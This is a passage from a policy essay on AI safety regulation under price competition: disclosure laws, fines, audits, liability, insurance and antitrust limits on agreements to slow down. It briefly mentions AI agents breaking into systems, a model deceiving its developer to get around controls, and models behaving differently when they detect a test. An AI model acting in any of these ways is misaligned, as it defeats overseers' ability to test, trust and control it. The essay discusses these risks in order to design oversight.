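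| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Californian law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It concerns catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one incident. These are the harms that customers have least reason to pay to prevent. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

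But much of what developers report stays secret. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public gets only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027. Unlike New Yorkers, who could look up a surgeon by name, a bank won't be able to use these totals to tell which developer lost control of a model. According to the California Legislature, amendments to earlier drafts removed the internal assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

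The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 apparently caused neither, so they would seem to count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around its controls and thereby greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

SB 53 legally requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for failing to. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose margins had collapsed could therefore legally lower its standards, though it would have to disclose the change.

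The fine is too small to change that calculation. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed much larger fines, up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $500 million in compute, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million. SB 53 may deter violations more through publicity than through fines. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* mentions the possible loss of customers' goodwill and notes that the law lets whistleblowers sue if their employer retaliates.

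These laws also don't cover some of the companies with the lowest profit margins. A company that only rents chips and sells access to someone else's open-weight model has not trained a frontier model, so SB 53's duties don't apply to it.

### Staffing ratios and inspections

Since 2004, California has set a minimum number of nurses per patient. In general wards, the limit was six patients per nurse until 2005, when it fell to five. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012) found that hospitals below the minimum hired more nurses, but the measures of patient safety they examined did not improve compared with other hospitals. Aiken and colleagues (2010), however, estimated that New Jersey would have had 13.9 percent fewer deaths after surgery with California's staffing levels. But they compared different hospitals at one time, so other differences between the hospitals might explain part of that figure.

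Minimum requirements reliably increase whatever inspectors measure. A minimum number of nurses, for example, leads hospitals to employ more nurses, but whether patients benefit depends on whether there were too few before. If a law required AI developers to use at least 5 percent of their compute for safety research, they would probably meet the target, but some might relabel product work or run large experiments of little value. Thin margins would make this more likely, because developers could meet the requirement and save on other things, as hospitals can when they have to keep their nurses.

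Inspectors can check results and procedures as well as staff numbers. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must pass inspections, either by a state agency or by a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues (2018) found little difference in patient outcomes between the two. Within 30 days of admission, 10.2 percent of patients died at privately accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-inspected ones. Every hospital in the comparison was inspected, so the study doesn't show what would happen without inspections.

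Barnett and colleagues (2017) found that the hospital death rate was 7.03 percent in weeks when Joint Commission inspectors arrived unannounced and 7.21 percent in the weeks before and after. Staff seem to take a little more care during inspections, and the improvement disappears when the inspectors leave. This suggests that giving inspectors continuous access is more useful than an annual visit, especially for AI models that can behave differently when they detect a test.

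### Audits and minimum standards for AI

The EU's AI Act sets the strongest binding rules for AI developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, that is about $390 million. The Commission can also order a model off the market.

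Because the fine depends on revenue, it remains a threat when margins fall. A developer with an operating margin of 2 percent could lose more than a year's operating profit. The Act also covers safety work that buyers can't see, because officials can ask for evidence of it. Its weakness is that the duties are broad, so their effect depends on what the Commission accepts as enough. Choi and colleagues note that the Commission has proposed delaying other parts of the Act until 2027, which they present as a sign that international competition makes regulation harder.

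Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors can check safeguards that outsiders can't see, but they may hesitate to criticise a company that chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For half of the factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and the researchers checked their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. An AI company with thin margins has more reason to look for a lenient auditor, so assigning and paying auditors independently would matter most in a price war.

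The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Then, on 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out its four layers. Each company promised to:

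- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and use
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest

The accord covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. These are mostly risks that customers can't judge. The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company also writes its own standards. Basu (2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.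 If margins fell sharply, a company could weaken its standards or leave the accord without paying a fine.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. But his administration has proposed overriding state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted that proposal by July. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting a federal standard, much of the American legal minimum for AI safety could disappear.

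In June 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure laws were no longer enough. He proposed a much stronger minimum, under which models would undergo compulsory outside tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block those that failed. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

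Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The objection has some merit, because testing costs about as much at a small company as at a large one. Tests that cost $20 million a year would take 4 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Public funding for the tests, or a threshold that exempts weaker models, would reduce large companies' advantage.

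Airline accidents continued to become rarer after 1978, when the United States deregulated fares but kept its safety rules. But *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents the following year, particularly if they were small. So safety standards can coexist with fierce price competition, but inspectors may need to pay closer attention to companies that are losing money.

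### How a minimum can fail

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never reduces total safety investment, but it doesn't always increase it. Suppose several companies build products on one provider's model, and each wants safety training worth 100 units in total. The provider supplies 40 and each company adds 60. If a regulator makes the provider supply 70, each company adds only 30, and the total is still 100. The products get safer only if the provider's minimum exceeds 100. A minimum of 120 for the finished products, however, would raise the total to at least 120.

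This offset depends on the companies having their own reason to invest. They would add little to a safeguard that protects only strangers, so the provider's extra work on it would be a real gain. (Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so this is an extension of the argument.)

A strict minimum can also drive a provider out of the market. If a provider earns $10 million a year from a model and the required safety work costs $8 million, it stays, but it leaves if a price war cuts its earnings to $6 million. Its exit protects the public from a model whose owner can't afford to make it safe, but reduces competition, and customers may turn to a supplier outside the regulator's reach. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but in practice a company close to leaving has the strongest reason to cheat.

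A regulator could instead subsidise safety work, which raises profits as well as investment. To increase total safety spending, the subsidy has to go to whoever decides that total. In the example above, that means the companies, because money for the provider would mostly replace what they were already spending. Subsidies are one of the few measures that make thin margins less of a problem, though taxpayers have to pay for them.

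### Liability

A company that has to compensate victims has a reason to prevent harm its customers don't care about. Choi and colleagues calculate how much it should pay. If D is again the harm to society from an unsafe system and C the benefit customers get from a safe one beyond what they pay, the right liability is

L = D / (1 + C)

Suppose the harm is 50, the company's profit is 1 and customers get a benefit of 3. The company should pay 12.5, a quarter of the harm, because it receives only a quarter of the total benefit. If it paid the full 50, it would hold back systems that society would be better off having.

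This formula leads a single company, or two that decide together, to choose the release date that is best for society, but it doesn't stop two rivals from racing. In the earlier example, each system had a 55 percent chance of being unsafe and an early firm kept 80 percent of the market. If the harm is 4 and the benefit 3, the formula gives the liability of 1 used in that example, and both firms release early. A liability above about 1.31 would make both wait, but a firm with no close rival would then delay some systems whose earlier release would be better for society.

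Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the first-mover advantage as well, for instance through public support for open-weight models. Such support would make it easier for customers to leave the leader but would also put more pressure on prices. Where such measures aren't enough, they support direct regulation of risky releases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe releases, and that sharing the winner's prize reduces the rush to be first.

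Medical malpractice law suggests that real liability is much less precise. In hospital records from New York in 1984, Localio and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. The victim of a cyberattack would have even more trouble showing which model helped the attacker. Liability can also lead to spending that does little to improve safety. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, found that state limits on malpractice liability reduced spending on elderly heart patients by 5 to 9 percent without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

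Thin margins weaken liability when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $20 million a year is worthwhile. But the developer can't lose more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year and it skips the safeguard. If a price war halves its assets, its expected loss falls to $5 million.

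Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive to invest in safety, because a developer would owe the premium whatever its margin, and an insurer could charge less to a developer with good safeguards. But insurers would have to be able to judge those safeguards, and few could cover a $100 billion loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should already lead developers to invest considerably in guarding against many types of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. Insurance would therefore be most useful for these catastrophes, which are also the risks that insurers find hardest to price.

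### Fewer competitors

If rivalry makes developers careless, a government could allow them to merge or make it harder for others to enter the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, because firms devote less of their resources to speed when they have fewer rivals. In an interview with UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with financial support, so that the remaining firms can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

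Hospital mergers give reason for caution about this, because they generally raised prices without detectably improving survival. Some American states have sought better results by exempting merging hospitals from antitrust law and supervising their prices and quality instead. In a 2022 policy paper, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, found that several of these mergers led to large price increases, especially after the supervision ended. The agency has long opposed such exemptions, but the findings are consistent with other research on hospital mergers.

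A merger raises margins, so it would protect safety budgets from a price war, but it gives the owners no new reason to spend the money on hidden safeguards. Fewer developers would also mean that more banks, hospitals and power companies relied on the same few models, so one flaw could cause failures in all of them at once. In Polborn's earlier model, the danger can be greatest when there are two competitors.

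A public project might get some of the benefit without a monopoly. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government-backed developer that puts safety before speed makes private firms more cautious too, as does a private firm that can convince its rivals it will go slowly. Anthropic argued nearly the opposite when it dropped its promise to pause, saying that the least careful developers would set the pace. Which is right depends on whether rivals treat a developer's caution as a reason to slow down or a chance to get ahead, and nobody has measured that for AI.

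### Agreements to slow down

Competing developers could agree to test for longer or train more slowly. Such an agreement may break antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that lose a private lawsuit under it pay three times the damage they caused.

The US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public, which is almost exactly the worry about price competition in AI. The Court held that a defence could not rest on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". AI developers that agreed on minimum prices to protect their safety budgets would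 almost certainly lose an antitrust case.

It is less clear whether developers may legally agree on tests or release dates. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against its harm to competition, and a shared test for biological risks could improve models without limiting how much any developer sells. An agreement to train more slowly looks more like a restriction on supply. Much depends on how narrow the agreement is and whether developers could make their models as safe with fewer restrictions.

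Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors, because companies have also agreed to be less safe. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. An agreement among AI developers on a common level of safeguards could likewise discourage developers from exceeding it.

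Developers can cooperate in ways that carry less legal risk. American law protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan before they carry it out. A 1984 law spares companies triple damages for joint research that they report to the government, and it could cover shared work on safety tests. None of these gives companies a general right to agree on the pace of AI development. Congress could grant that right, or the government could limit the pace itself, which would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement.

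A legal agreement could still fail if its members couldn't check on each other. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep pacing themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but can make the race's final stage less stable.

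Thin margins reduce what a developer gains from cheating on such an agreement, because each extra sale earns little. But a developer that is running out of money may cheat anyway because it can't wait for the long-term benefit. A slower pace gives safety researchers more time but doesn't ensure that anyone funds them. An agreement would therefore improve hidden safety more reliably if it specified the tests that developers had to finish before moving on.
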